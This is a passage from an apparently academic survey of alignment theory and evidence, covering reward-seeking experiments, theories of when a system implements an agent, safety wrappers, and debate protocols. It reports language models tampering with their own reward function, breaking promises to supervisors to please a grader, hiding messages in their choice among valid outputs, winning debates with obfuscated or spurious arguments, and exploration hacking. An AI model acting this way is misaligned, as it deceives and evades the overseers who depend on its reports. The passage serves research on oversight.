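The last prediction is that systems trained on reward come to seek it, and perhaps to tamper with it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid-based safety tests for language models and found that further reinforcement learning did not correct the models' exploitation of flawed rewards. Such exploitation is not enough to confirm the prediction. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so one would expect exploitation even from a system with no concept of reward.

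A better test must separate what the reward process favours from what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores answers during training, favours one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Each copy should use the grader's favoured style in its documents more often than the other copy does if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows users.

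The researchers ran this on four training stages of a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the grader's rival was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the effect changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested a choice with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. At a late stage of training, it broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, but 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. At an early stage the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over training.

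These comparisons count against simpler explanations. A habit of finishing tasks would not by itself explain why the model changed its quotation marks to suit a grader. If later versions were just better at absorbing documents, the gaps between the other authorities should have widened too. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its rewards. On one coding style, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

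The evidence has some weaknesses. The increase during o3's training was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two. The researchers had also trained one test model to please users, but when the method compared users with the grader, it failed to detect that preference in three of the four tests. They think the model's training was at fault, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The o3 results also come from one company's training run, before any safety training.

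The study still supports its idealised prediction better than the other experiments support the other three. It is evidence against a strong form of Turner's view, in which reward only reinforces behaviour and plays no part in what the network tries to do. His later position, which allows for more reward-seeking, fits the results better.

The work by Højmark and colleagues is much weaker evidence for the argument that an advanced agent would seize its reward channel. They count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whatever the model's reason for seeking reward. A model that tries to please its evaluators would qualify, but it might never touch the channel if it believed they would object. AIXI would take control of the channel even if they objected, provided that doing so increased its total reward.

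Experiments on tampering itself have produced smaller effects. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that this happened in less than 1% of cases and under artificial training conditions. Retraining and harmlessness training did not eliminate the behaviour, but according to the review it is uncertain whether it would arise without this series of tasks.

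A low rate of tampering is consistent with the theory, which predicts tampering only when the agent looks far enough ahead for the reward gained to exceed the reward lost. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that had learned a general habit of cheating could tamper at the same rate. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by varying the reward lost by tampering and the number of steps that remain afterwards. A reward-maximiser should start to tamper once the gain exceeds the loss, while tampering out of habit should depend more on how closely the situation resembles the training tasks.

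## When a physical system counts as implementing an agent model

Experiments can show that a network behaves like an idealised agent in the situations researchers have tried. Applying a theorem to the network in other situations requires the stronger claim that the network implements the agent in the theorem. That agent has beliefs and a goal, whereas a running computer has voltages, so someone has to specify which voltages correspond to which beliefs. Philosophers of computing have known for decades that such a correspondence is far too easy to find for its existence alone to show that the network implements the agent.

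### A rock that runs a program

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and tries to revise the concept of implementation so that Putnam's conclusion no longer follows.

Consider a machine with two states, A and B, that switches from one to the other every minute, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it very slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states in successive minutes *s*1 to *s*7, and label them like this:

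| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's state | *s*1 | *s*2 | *s*3 | *s*4 | *s*5 | *s*6 | *s*7 |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If "A" means "*s*1, *s*3, *s*5 or *s*7" and "B" means "*s*2, *s*4 or *s*6", the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine. Such a mapping exists for any machine that takes no input and any object that keeps changing.

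Chalmers objects that the labels describe only one run. A real two-state machine would move from A to B however it had reached A, and even if its surroundings had been slightly different. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have entered a state with no label. The mapping must therefore also hold for what would have happened under other conditions.

Even a rock can meet this requirement if it contains a clock, which moves reliably through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can be labelled with one run of the machine. With the dial at 2, they can be labelled with a run that starts from a state the machine has not yet visited, and further settings can cover any states that remain. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every machine without input. Chalmers concludes that such machines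 have too little structure to be interesting. When a machine has inputs, its next state depends on which input it receives, so the mapping must also hold for inputs that never arrived. The rock fails this test because its clock goes through the same states whatever the input.

A definition that takes inputs into account can still count too many systems as implementing a computation. Imagine two devices, one that always outputs 0 and one that works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 regardless. If the first device also has a dial and a record of all its past inputs, every possible history leaves it in a different physical state, and each state can be labelled with whatever the prime-tester would be doing after that history. The definition so far would therefore count the first device as testing for primes, even though it never does. Alignment researchers face a similar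 problem when two networks give the same answers but only one may be reasoning about its grader.

Chalmers's solution is to describe a machine's state as a list of components, each in its own region of the object, with rules for how each component depends on the others. The mapping must hold for every combination of component states. Fake implementations are still possible, but only if each component keeps a record of all the others. A fake with three components triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as large. Chalmers still considers these fakes a flaw in his definition. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

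Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects using what a system would have done to decide what it implements. That dispute is about whether running a program could produce a mind, and alignment researchers can leave it open. They want to know what a system would do in situations that have not occurred, so a mapping that holds only for the actual run does not help them.

### Two senses of implementation

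In *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, Wiggershaus distinguishes two senses of "implement". In the first, which programmers often use, a program implements a specification if it correctly does what the specification requires. The program and the specification are both abstract, and people set the standard of correctness, just as they decide that a coffee-maker is broken if it makes no coffee. In the second, a physical object implements an abstract machine if its physical states mirror the machine's states.

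A logic gate shows why the physical sense is hard to define. Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND. If 5 volts means "false", the same gate computes OR. Wiggershaus argues that such mappings depend on the people who set them up, and *Implementation-as* accordingly treats physical computation as something that happens when people use a material system as a tool to compute a function. *Computation in Context* (2024) accepts that every object implements everything under some labelling, but argues that claims about implementation are still informative once the context fixes a labelling.

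The cryptographic failures show that both senses matter. The shuffled training programs failed in the first sense, because they did not follow the procedure in the proof. The Kyber devices computed the right outputs, and their physical states mirrored the algorithm's, but they leaked their keys through timing, which the mapping ignored.

A trained network fits neither sense neatly. Engineers know how voltages on a chip correspond to numbers in the network, because they designed the chip, but not how those numbers correspond to an agent's beliefs and goals. This second correspondence relates two abstract objects, as in the first sense, but no designer's convention settles it, because nobody wrote the learned algorithm. The way people use the network cannot settle it either, because whether a network is planning to deceive its users should not depend on what they think it is computing.

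### Goals that fit any behaviour

Goals can be assigned to a system as easily as labels can be assigned to the rock. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 for following the policy exactly and 0 for any departure from it. The policy maximises this function, so by this standard even a rock lying still counts as a perfect optimiser.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) formalise how an observer can explain a system's behaviour by imagining an environment that the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The explanation is permissible if the behaviour maximises the system's chance of succeeding at least once. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some such environment, because the observer can always imagine one where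 the first departure from that behaviour rules out success from then on. McGregor and his co-authors doubt that this explanation is ever useful, but their framework has no way to rank it below a better one.

They also show that one cannot work out a system's beliefs without considering its goal. Suppose a system succeeds on its first move with probability 0.9 and then enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. The system cannot tell the rooms apart. If it wants to succeed at least once, it should always choose B, because its choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded. An observer who didn't know its goal might conclude that it believed it was in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

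### Ways to narrow the choice

One could look inside the system and require the beliefs attributed to its internal states to follow Bayes' rule. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) define an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state probabilities for hidden facts about the world. The interpretation also includes a model of how those facts produce the system's inputs. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the new state's probabilities match the result of updating the old state's probabilities on that input.

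One of their examples is a counter that stores only *d*, the number of heads it has seen minus the number of tails. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2<sup>*d*</sup> to 1. When *d* is 3, they are 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. But the counter works just as well for coins that land heads three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, for which the odds are 3<sup>*d*</sup> to 1. Nothing in the counter's workings favours either interpretation. Its workings also don't depend on what it is connected to, so if someone attached it to a rain gauge, it would still count as having beliefs about coins.

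The condition excludes some systems. If a finite system can move from any state to any other on any input, a single observation could lead to every state, so all the states must represent the same belief. Taken literally, this rules out real computers, since a stray particle could flip any bit of memory. A usable version would need a limit on acceptable noise. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the idea to goals, using decision problems in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world (POMDPs). It requires the system's actions to be optimal given its supposed beliefs. Few trained networks are likely to meet that standard exactly.

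Another approach is to penalise contrived goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a measure of how much of an agent a policy is. Roughly, a goal and prior score the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy by that goal, minus the length of the shortest description of the goal and prior. The policy's score is the highest that any goal and prior give. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. The goal of following exactly that policy also takes about 1,000 bits, so that goal gives a score of about zero. If the goal of winning at chess, with a suitable prior, takes 200 bits, and no program shorter than 900 bits plays as well, the policy scores at least 700. A rock cannot score highly for any goal, because a very short program is enough to do nothing.

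Nobody can calculate this score for a real network, since no program can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object. It is also unclear whether a high score determines what the agent wants. Kosoy conjectured that two goals that fit the same AIXI-like policy must be equivalent in a certain sense, but this was false in its original form. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. For example, a system that perfectly pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that perfectly fails at the opposite goal, and both descriptions are about equally short. Kosoy's measure avoids this problem because it depends only on how well the system does, which seems reasonable for a chess program but less so for people, who make systematic mistakes.

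Causal abstraction is a testable form of Chalmers's requirement about parts. Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, and that a particular part of its activity carries the partial sum. An experimenter runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then repeats the first run with the partial-sum activity copied from the second. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. The network implements the algorithm to the extent that interventions on its parts have the same effects as the matching interventions in the algorithm. Researchers could test an agent model the same way by changing the activity that supposedly represents a belief, such as the belief that someone is watching, and checking whether the network's actions change as the model predicts.

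This test faces a version of Putnam's problem. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, language models with random weights got perfect scores on the test even though they could not do the task at all. Chalmers had seen a similar danger, since a mapping that draws on the whole system at once leaves no sense in which the system has separate parts. Researchers therefore have to restrict the translation and justify the restriction, because otherwise the translation itself may perform the computation they attribute to the network.

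Capable behaviour can also limit how one interprets a system. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, although an agent that handles only immediate goals need not have. They also proved that one can recover the model from the agent's choices. For example, to estimate the probability that an action leads to some outcome, one can offer the agent a choice between two goals: that the outcome occurs at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or that it occurs more often. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 30, it is acting as though the probability is about 30%.

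The theorem avoids the problem of contrived goals because the experimenter chooses the goals and gives them to the agent as inputs. The agent has to respond well to many goals that it might never meet in use. However, the theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment in which no mistake is permanent. It also relies only on behaviour, so a giant table of correct choices would "contain" a world model too. It therefore supports the claim that a capable system has knowledge of its environment, but it does not show where that knowledge is in a network or what the system would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

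### Agents without a fixed boundary

All these methods assume that someone has already picked out the system and its inputs and outputs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that this choice is unclear for a person, whose inputs might be light on the retina or signals at the edge of the brain. It is also unclear for an AI agent that writes notes to itself, since one could treat the notes either as outputs that later become inputs or as part of the agent's memory.

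An embedded agent has no given boundary, and it is smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot hold a complete description of that world. The world can also alter the agent's parts, which could break the mapping between the agent and its formal model. Chalmers allows that his conditions might not have to hold in extraordinary circumstances. But an agent that can edit its own memory or weights might create such circumstances, and might then no longer implement the model used to predict its decision.

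In Joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter remove AIXI's boundary in the most direct way, by having the agent predict its own actions along with its perceptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that they did not offer it as a good solution.

As a result, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one of which predicts action A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. When it considers taking A, it shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in favour of the first. It may then choose A because taking it would be evidence that the world is in a good state, even if A does nothing to improve the world.

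Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple world, in which each perception just copies the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, it never settles into confidently predicting the copy, and the probability it gives to the whole series of perceptions falls to zero. Under AIXI's prior, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number. But in the theorem an adversary chooses the actions, and no program could generate them. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose these, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in reasonable environments.

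Joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. If one rescales them at each step, the failure disappears, and the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open. Other theorists had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, which motivated them to give AIXI a reflective oracle. They may be right, but these theorems do not prove it for an agent that chooses its own actions.

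Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version with a reflective oracle, whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. This agent still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would value a chance to improve its own thinking. Orseau and Ring went much further and modelled the agent as only some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. Their model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

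### Which programs a universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2021, is an attempt to determine which programs the universe is running. An agent could then locate itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's source code, so nobody would have to draw a boundary around it in advance. The agent's goals could also concern things it never observes, because they would depend on which programs run and what they output.

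In this theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform calculates from a hypothesis how far the physical state depends on a program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, so according to the theory there is at least a 70% chance that the universe runs the program. The figure is 100% for a screen that always displays the output and zero for a rock whose state does not depend on it.

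Chalmers asked what an object would have done given a different input, whereas the bridge transform concerns what the world would have been like if a program had produced a different output. This counterfactual makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the program's output. If an ordinary probability distribution represented that uncertainty, the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running. The theory therefore uses a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each plan by the distribution that is worst for that plan.

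The transform gives only a lower bound. It can show that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physics might reveal the program in details the hypothesis left out. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that a rock tests for primes, but it cannot rule it out.

An agent that plans for the worst case and can never rule out that a program is running would have to assume that every program it dislikes is running, whatever it does. The theory avoids this by allowing only goals for which running more programs is never worse. For an agent with such a goal, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome. People can easily imagine worse outcomes, so the theory does not appear to fit human values. Kosoy's 2023 overview offers only "wildly speculative" explanations of how the restriction might make sense.

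The 2021 results also cover only finite sets of programs and a finite span of time, and they do not include the improved regret bounds that the theory was meant to make possible. The theory also seems unable to define an ideal agent, as AIXI does for agents with a boundary, and can only measure how much of an agent something is. Kosoy hopes to combine such a measure with the bridge transform to make an "agent detector", which would take any hypothesis about the universe and list the agents in it. She does not know how this would work out for humans. Applying it to a data centre would also require a hypothesis about how the hardware's state depends on the outputs of the programs inside a trained network, and nobody has written those programs down.

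## Guarantees for systems with learned parts

Some guarantees don't require knowing which program a trained network has learned. Engineers can use a simpler system to check the network's outputs, or train the network in a game that only safe behaviour should win. They can also try to calculate from its weights how often it will misbehave. Theorems support each approach, but every theorem requires some assumption about the learned part.

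### Wrapping the learned part

In her reply to Wyeth under *Modeling versus Implementation*, Kosoy listed ways to use a heuristic, such as a trained network, inside a system and still have a theorem about the whole system. One way is to conjecture that the heuristic has the property the proof depends on, then test the conjecture. The others require much less of the heuristic.

One way to get a guarantee for a system with a learned heuristic is to require a certificate, which is a formal proof supplied with each suggestion. A simple program checks the proof before the system acts on the suggestion. For example, a network might propose a railway timetable together with a list of where every train will be at every minute. A short program can confirm that no two trains ever occupy the same stretch of track at once. If that program is correct, it will reject any timetable that would allow a collision,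 regardless of how the network works internally.

The certificate covers only what someone has managed to specify, and the network can still choose among valid answers. If 1,024 timetables pass the check, the choice of one can carry a hidden ten-bit message. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises this problem in its alignment team's 2025 research agenda. It expects the number of valid answers to an open-ended task to grow exponentially with the length of the task, and would like an algorithm that makes the choice suitably random.

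Kosoy also suggests proving that the whole system does no worse than a fixed, simple policy, such as doing nothing, whatever the heuristic does. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that no single step can lose more than 1 point. A wrapper lets the network act but permanently disconnects it once its running total falls to −100. The system can never finish below −101, even if the network always chooses the most harmful action. Over a million steps, that is a loss of at most about 0.0001 per step. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle is a similar guarantee, with the user's own performance as the baseline instead of a fixed policy.

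This proof requires strong assumptions about the world, though none about the network. A network that controls a dam could break the one-point limit with a single command. In a world with traps, doing nothing after the disconnection might no longer score 0. And if the network could tamper with the score, the wrapper might never disconnect it.

Kosoy's last suggestion, which she calls "quite speculative", is for cases where no guarantee holds for every possible heuristic. One might still prove that the system is safe with a random heuristic, and therefore with any heuristic that looks random to an observer with limited computing power. Suppose a heuristic suggests 40-bit commands and only one possible command is harmful, but recognising it takes a day of simulation, which is too slow for a filter. A random suggestion is harmful about once in a trillion times. As in cryptographic reductions,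 if a heuristic produced the harmful command noticeably more often, the simulation would distinguish its suggestions from random ones. So a heuristic that looks random to anyone with a day of computing time must be nearly as safe as a random one.

The difficulty is that people train networks to get suggestions that are better than random. Kosoy's more optimistic version allows the heuristic to do some computation on top of a random-looking source. She concedes that a real heuristic might do more computation than the theorem allows. The theorem would then guarantee nothing, though she thinks it would still be some evidence that the overall design is robust.

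### What optimal debaters can prove

Wrappers work best when a simple program can recognise a good answer or a bad outcome. Debate is meant for questions where neither a program nor an unaided person can do this. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two equally capable AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner.

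"AI safety via debate" proves that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. A simple game shows how debate can save the judge so much work. Alice claims that a very long computation ends in "yes", and states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Bob picks the half that he thinks contains an error. Alice then states the memory's contents in the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way until only one step is left, which the judge can check directly.

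A trillion steps is about 2<sup>40</sup>, so after 40 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it directly. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half contains an error at every stage, and Bob can choose that half. If her claim is true, she can answer truthfully throughout and the last step will be correct. A computer with *s* bits of memory has only 2<sup>*s*</sup> possible states, so it can run for at most that many steps without repeating a state. The number of rounds therefore grows in proportion to the memory, while the computation may be exponentially longer.

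*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this might work with people. One AI writes a large change to some software and another looks for bugs in it. They argue about a function, then about one step of that function, and finally about which version of a library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

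The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Alice knows the state of the memory at any point and Bob knows which half is wrong. Trials with people, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020, showed that without this assumption a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, so that one must be false but nobody can tell which. With 100 subclaims and one hidden error, an honest opponent who has to name the false one will be wrong 99 times out of 100. To the judge, this looks the same as a failed attack on a sound argument.

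These are called obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that they arose naturally in the trials, which suggests that training could produce them too. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids them by giving up the step-by-step narrowing. An honest debater with realistic computing power can always win under this protocol, but the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form a person could check. For the software example, this would mean documentation complete enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

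### Prover and estimator

Prover-estimator debate still narrows the dispute, but it no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

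This removes the advantage of obfuscation. If 100 subclaims contain one hidden error, Bob can give each a 99% probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. A dishonest Alice therefore loses on average.

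An honest Alice may face the same estimates. If her conclusion needs all 100 subclaims to be true and each has a probability of 99%, the probability that all are true could be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on whether the errors tend to occur together. Bob can use this doubt to defeat a sound argument. But if her conclusion needs only any 90 of the 100 to be true, its probability is at least 90.9%, however the errors are related. The second argument is stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't much affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she can find a stable argument whose subclaims she can solve.

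When Alice has only unstable arguments for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. A false stability assumption therefore makes the system less useful, but it doesn't lead the judge to accept falsehoods. The assumption could still fail often, since UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might begin by restating the question, and a mistake there would invalidate the rest of the argument.

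The theorem covers fewer problems than the 2018 one. Both "yes" and "no" answers must have proofs that someone could check in a reasonable time with the help of human judgement, and those judgements must be right. The theorem also uses a notion of equilibrium in which Alice first commits to a strategy and Bob then adapts to it. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which works only if her strategy stays fixed.

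An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given others) instead of the separate probability of each subclaim. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and a revision dated July 2026 describes it. Unlike the error in OCB2, this one was found before anyone had built a standard on the theorem.

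### From the game to a trained system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI published a sketch of one for debate in 2025. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well enough.
3. The systems will behave similarly after deployment.
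4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The prover-estimator theorem mainly supports the second claim, and it still takes the human answers as given. People may be consistently wrong about some subjects, and a debater could steer the argument towards those subjects. UK AISI proposes to assume only that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could reverse the result. A commenter on the agenda doubts that systematic error has a neat definition, because almost any error looks systematic given a detailed enough model of a person.

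The first claim concerns whether training reaches the equilibrium. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, says that guarantees about an equilibrium hold only if training converges closely enough to it. A simple game shows that it might not. Alice controls a number *x* and wants the product *xy* to be large, while Bob controls *y* and wants it to be small. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. Suppose each player follows the gradient of their own score, so that at every step *x* increases by 0.1*y* and *y* decreases by 0.1*x*. They then circle the equilibrium, getting about 0.5% farther from it with each step. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as at the start.

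Other update rules do converge in this game, but that doesn't show which rule would work for two large networks. According to the agenda, learning theory guarantees convergence to near-optimal play only for convex problems, and training neural networks is not a convex problem. A capable model might also deliberately interfere with convergence by never trying the behaviour that training would reinforce (exploration hacking).

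Irving, who helped invent debate, has since started Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026 as Sequent. He started it with other researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies how networks learn. Resolution aims to prove that protocols such as debate become safe given enough training, data and other resources, under certain assumptions about the training process. It says it is not trying to prove guarantees for neural networks, but it hopes to bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions, even if they never strictly hold. One of its research questions is which equilibria practical training can reach. It would consider a method useless if its equilibria were safe but training could not reach them.

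This modest and fairly honest position accepts some distance, in Kosoy's terms, between the theorem and the code, and relies on experiments to determine how large it is. However, the Q-learning example shows that a system can violate several conditions of a theorem and still work well, so we can't tell whether debate training is safe by counting the conditions it violates. Resolution expects its theories to be toy ones and intends to test them even where it has a formal proof.

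The last two claims in the safety case cause trouble even if training converges. A theorem of this kind usually guarantees correct answers in all but a small fraction *ε* of cases. If *ε* is one in a million, a system that answers a billion questions could make about 1,000 mistakes. Learning theory typically treats mistakes as randomly scattered, so few would fall on the questions that matter most. But a strategic model could make its mistakes on those questions. Continued training during deployment can correct for changes in the kinds of question people ask, but only after the model has made a mistake. UK AISI's simplest suggestion is to average over many outputs so that no single answer decides anything. That could help with research advice, for example, but it is hard to apply to a single irreversible action.

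### Debate in practice

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind trained a model through debate on mathematics problems of roughly competition difficulty and measured how its accuracy changed. The model played both parts, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob got the remainder. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

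Without Bob, Alice soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at recognising correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Debate is meant for situations where nobody has the correct answers, so developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

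The result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but made the criticism less detailed and sometimes less clear. Kenton and colleagues think that training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

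These are failures of the safety case's second claim. The judge's bias meant that the rules rewarded something other than correctness, and a theorem that assumes accurate judgements cannot show which biases a judge has. The experiment also differs from prover-estimator debate in almost every detail. Bob gave no probabilities, nobody narrowed the dispute down to a small subclaim, and both roles changed during training. The experiment is encouraging evidence for adversarial criticism as a training method, but only indirect evidence for the theorem.

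Debate can also help human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A weighted vote among several judges who had read the debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

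The improvement is clear, but a judge who is right on 57.6% of two-way choices is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but their statistical test did not distinguish the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, from chance.

AI judges gave mixed results. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the evidence for that drop is weaker. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. In more varied panels, the reverse was true.

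Neither study tests the important case of debaters trained to persuade human judges. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters to persuade an AI judge, while Carro and colleagues used human judges but did not train the debaters to persuade them. A debater trained for long enough on human verdicts might find human preferences equivalent to the AI judge's preference for long critiques.

It is also uncertain how well debate will work as the gap in ability widens. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill. In all four, though, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Under the 2018 theorem, a judge can supervise vastly more powerful debaters, but the theorem assumes that the honest debater always plays perfectly.

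### Calculating behaviour from the weights

Debate relies on samples of behaviour, since a judge can only assess answers that someone has asked for. A network that causes a disaster once in ten million uses may never do so in training or testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of such events directly from the network's weights.

The average output of a single artificial neuron can be calculated from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without running random trials. Suppose the neuron receives two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A standard formula then gives the neuron's average output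 as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random trials would typically be off by about 0.006.

In a network with many layers, the inputs to later neurons don't follow an exact bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the distribution of these inputs with numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and correlations, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the network's inputs and approximates how each layer changes the cumulants.

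Their theorem concerns simple networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and *n* neurons in each. For sufficiently small typical errors *ε*, the time their method and ordinary sampling need is of the order of

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

respectively. The advantage over sampling therefore grows with the width of the network. Wu and colleagues tested networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, the squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than with sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

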